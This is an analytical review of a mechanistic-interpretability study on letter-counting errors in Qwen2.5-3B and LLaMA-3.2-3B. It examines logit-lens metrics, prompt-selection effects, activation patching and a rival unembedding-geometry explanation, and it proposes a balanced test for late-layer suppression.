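Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the count. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), a study of models that copy wrong answers from their prompts, distinguishes probe accuracy from logit-lens accuracy. High probe accuracy means that someone can decode the answer from the residual stream, whereas high logit-lens accuracy means that the answer lies along a direction that the model itself decodes at the end. If a probe can recover the answer but the logit lens cannot, the unembedding does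 not yet produce any preference for late layers to reverse.

### How the study divided the work

The researchers used the logit difference for activation patching, partly because it is linear in the (normalised) residual stream. They also argue that the probability gap is too sensitive to small logit changes once the correct token has become unlikely. The softmax actually makes the gap less sensitive in that case, because probabilities saturate near zero, but this is also a good reason to use the logit difference.

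The character-counting study used the probability gap to measure suppression, with the sign reversed so that a positive value means the correct answer has the lower probability. It applied the logit lens before each attention layer, before each MLP layer and at the end of the network, so that every change in the gap could be assigned to one attention or MLP layer. It plotted the average over about 100 wrongly answered prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. The caption calls the plotted quantity a logit difference but equates higher values with suppression, which fits only the sign-reversed gap.

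Datta and colleagues say they use the logit difference to track preference "across layers and components", but they use it only in their patching results. Their evidence that the right count builds up through the layers comes from the probes. So the study never plots the preference between answers separately from the answers' combined probability, and an increase in either can widen the probability gap.

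### How large the late suppression is

The gap opened mostly in the last two layers. The study reports these average effects:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression by the penultimate MLP layer | 4% | Negligible |
| Suppression by the final attention layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| Suppression by the final MLP layer | 8% | 7.5% |
| Rise in the favoured answer's probability over the whole final layer | 30% | 7% |

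Qwen's favoured answer is "1". LLaMA has no fixed favourite, so the 7% presumably refers to whichever answer it gave on each prompt.

It isn't clear how the last row relates to the others. Qwen's final attention and MLP layers add up to 17%, not 30%, and "suppression" could mean either a rise in the gap or a fall in the correct answer's probability. If all the figures are percentage points averaged over the same prompts, the two meanings imply very different changes in the final layer:

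| | Observed answer | Correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, if suppression is a rise in the gap | +30 | +13 | +17 |
| Qwen, if suppression is a fall in the correct answer | +30 | −17 | +47 |
| LLaMA, if suppression is a rise in the gap | +7 | −0.7 | +7.7 |
| LLaMA, if suppression is a fall in the correct answer | +7 | −7.7 | +14.7 |

If suppression means a rise in the gap, the probability of Qwen's correct answer rises by 13 points in the layer that supposedly suppresses it. Qwen's preference for the observed answer over the correct one might not change. Suppose the final layer raises the observed answer's probability from 0.23 to 0.53 and the correct answer's from 0.10 to 0.23. The observed answer gains 30 points and the gap grows by 17, matching the reported figures, but the observed answer is 2.3 times as likely as the correct one both before and after. The layer would only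 have moved probability from the rest of the vocabulary to the two counts. These starting values are invented, and the published figures could also be relative changes, but a plot of the logit difference would show whether the preference changed.

### A gap that the sample guarantees

The lens plot covers only prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts, the observed answer has a higher final probability than the correct one by definition, so the gap must be positive by the end of the network. Datta and colleagues note that the range within one standard deviation of the average is mostly positive and take this as a sign that suppression is the dominant behaviour, but the choice of prompts already explains the positive values at the end of the network. The plot is useful for showing where in the network the gap opens.

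For LLaMA, choosing the prompts this way could also explain why the gap opens late. Suppose the three counts each have a probability of 1/3 before the final layer, which then raises one of them at random to 0.40 and lowers the other two to 0.30. The model will be wrong on two thirds of the prompts, and on all of those the gap will open by 10 percentage points in the final layer. But the correct answer's average probability over all the prompts will still be 1/3, so the layer doesn't systematically lower it. The 7.5% reported for LLaMA is smaller than the 10 points that chance produces in this example. Randomness of this kind is a real possibility because LLaMA's answers were close to uniform.

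Qwen's result is harder to explain by chance, because the model nearly always answers "1". The prompts it gets wrong are therefore mostly those whose correct answer is "2" or "3". A late layer that always favoured "1" would widen the gap on all of them, but it would help the correct answer on the prompts left out of the plot. Datta and colleagues say that the final MLP layer amplifies a fixed answering strategy. That description is more accurate than their claim that late components systematically weaken correct signals, since a constant push towards "1" doesn't depend on the correct answer.

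### What the patching adds

The researchers also used activation patching to see which components contribute to the count and which work against it. They corrupted each prompt by changing the word, the letter or both, and kept a pair only if the logit difference was positive on the clean prompt and at least 0.5 higher than on the corrupted one. The patching results therefore come from prompts on which the model favoured the right answer, unlike the lens plot, which covers prompts it got wrong.

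The two samples can overlap because the logit difference subtracts the average logit of the two wrong answers from the logit of the correct one. Suppose a model assigns logits of 3, 2 and 0 to "1", "2" and "3". If the correct answer is "2", the logit difference is +0.5, so the prompt could qualify for patching even though the model answers "1". If the correct answer is "3", the logit difference is −2.5 and the prompt does not qualify. With a model like Qwen, the patching sample may therefore contain few prompts whose answer is "3".

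The researchers found no attention head that specialised in carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. Many layers showed mild restoration, below 5%, and the researchers conclude that the information is scattered across heads. They also found a head in Qwen2.5-3B that lowered the restoration score by 10–15%. They label it L32 H4, place it in the final layer, and treat it as support for the 9% suppression by that layer's attention.

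But Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and Qwen's model card. Layer 32 is the fourth from last if numbering starts at 0 and the fifth from last if it starts at 1. The label may be a misprint. If it is correct, the head does not belong to the attention layer whose suppression it is supposed to confirm.

The head's score may also exaggerate its usual effect. The researchers weighted each restoration score by its own absolute value when averaging, so that small scores would not dilute strong ones. If nine scores are +0.02 and the tenth is −0.30, the ordinary mean is about −0.01 but the weighted mean is −0.18. A head can therefore look strongly suppressive even if it slightly raises the logit difference in most cases and strongly lowers it in only a few.

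More fundamentally, the patching can't confirm the lens result for Qwen because a patch detects only what differs between the two prompts. A component that pushes equally towards "1" on both prompts scores zero. Head L32 H4 may suppress whichever count the prompt supports, much as copy suppression heads suppress a word the model is about to repeat, but that would be a different mechanism from a fixed preference for "1".

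### A rival explanation

A model could also miscount without any suppression if the count never reached the digit logits. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that this happens in Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models. His probes decoded counts almost perfectly, but the directions carrying them were nearly perpendicular to the digits' unembedding vectors, with cosines of at most 0.032, about what random directions would give. Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, also attribute errors in single-digit counting to a geometric obstacle between the count and the output.

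Garcia tested the idea on Qwen3-8B by retraining only the unembedding vectors of the nine digits. When he compared only the digits' scores, accuracy at counting named things in a passage rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. The count must still have been in the final stream, in a form that the original unembedding did not decode. This is good evidence that representing a count and expressing it are separate problems. It doesn't rule out suppression, since a late component could lower a digit's logit without erasing the count.

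The retrained model still got 0% when it wrote freely. With a small update to its attention weights, it reached 83.1% on a mixture of counting and addition tasks. Before that update, the correct digit in letter-counting prompts had a median rank of 32,265th in the whole vocabulary at the last layer. Much of the failure probably came from the model not producing any digit, rather than preferring the wrong one. On prompts like these, the probability gap would be close to zero whichever count the logit difference favoured.

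The two explanations predict different logit differences in earlier layers. If late components override the right count, the logit difference should favour that count at some point and then turn against it. If the count never lines up with the digits, the logit difference should never reliably favour the right count.

### Later studies of neighbouring tasks

Venkatesh tracked the logit difference between the correct and wrong counts across layers, but for repeated words rather than letters. Given ten repetitions of "apple", Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answers "14". In the lens readings, "10" was the leading number when the residual stream entered layer 26, and that layer's MLP put "14" ahead. On its own, this looks like a clear case of a late component overriding the right answer.

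But "10" was also the leading number for 11 and 12 repetitions, so the provisional answer was right for ten words partly by luck. A probe could decode the true count, but the provisional answer that the MLP layer overrode did not follow it closely.

Venkatesh also replaced that MLP layer's output with its average from prompts listing different words, which is the kind of intervention that the letter-counting study lacks:

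| Repetitions | Answer after the replacement | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | +2.62 |
| 9 | 9 | +5.88 |
| 10 | 11 | +3.75 |
| 11 | 11 | +5.38 |
| 12 | 13 | +5.88 |
| 15 | 14 | +1.88 |

The logit difference moved towards the correct answer every time, so the layer contributes to the error, but the answer was correct at only three of the six lengths. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting the corresponding MLP layer's output to zero never corrected an answer, and for eight repetitions it changed the right answer to "7". Each result comes from a single prompt, so the exact numbers may not generalise.

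The same MLP layer in the 3B model can also push towards the right answer. When commas separated the words, the model correctly counted ten of them, and the layer favoured "10" over "14" by 4.13. Although the layer pushes towards the wrong answer in another format, it does not simply suppress correct answers.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven instruction-tuned models to count the words in the same 1,300 lists. Probes on the last layer recovered the true length in 85–96% of the cases that each model got wrong. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B was counting an 11-item list and had already produced the first "1". It then assigned a probability of 0.885 to "2" and 0.111 to another "1". These probabilities sum to 0.996, so the error came from the model's preference for "2" over "1", not from a low combined probability.

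Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number when the correct length was odd. In each model, the researchers multiplied a late MLP layer's output by −0.5. This corrected 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma, which suggests that similar errors can have different internal causes. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, the same change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong, so testing an intervention only on wrong answers can make a harmful change seem helpful.

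### What survives, and how to test the rest

The letter-counting study gives good evidence that the count is readable near the word while the model answers at about chance. It also shows that Qwen's final layers give much more probability to "1", whatever happens to the correct answer. The evidence that these layers reverse an earlier preference for the correct count is much weaker. For LLaMA, the late gap may largely result from which prompts the researchers plotted.

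A decisive test would apply both metrics to the same prompts, including those the model answers correctly. At every lens reading, the researchers would record the logit difference between the correct count and each rival, along with the pair's combined probability. They would need equal numbers of prompts for each count, because otherwise a lens that always favoured "2" would appear to identify the correct count. An override would appear as a logit difference that favours the correct count for all three answers and then reverses in the last layers.

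They would then remove the output of each suspected component. The result should depend on what the component does:

| What the component does | Effect of removal when the answer is "2" or "3" | Effect of removal when the answer is "1" |
|---|---|---|
| Works against the correct count | Logit difference rises | Logit difference rises |
| Always favours "1" | Logit difference from "1" rises | Logit difference falls |
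| Raises all the counts equally | Logit difference hardly changes, combined probability falls | Logit difference hardly changes, combined probability falls |

If the researchers remove the output by replacing it with its average over counting prompts, a constant push towards "1" will remain. Setting the output to zero or to its average over unrelated prompts would remove the push, but either could disturb the model in other ways. Repeating the removal with random components from the same layers would help measure that disturbance.

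Accuracy on the balanced set would then help to show whether a constant preference for "1" was hiding a correct answer. Removing that preference could leave the model guessing among the three counts and still scoring a third. Accuracy should rise well above a third only if the rest of the network already favours the right count in a form that the unembedding can read.
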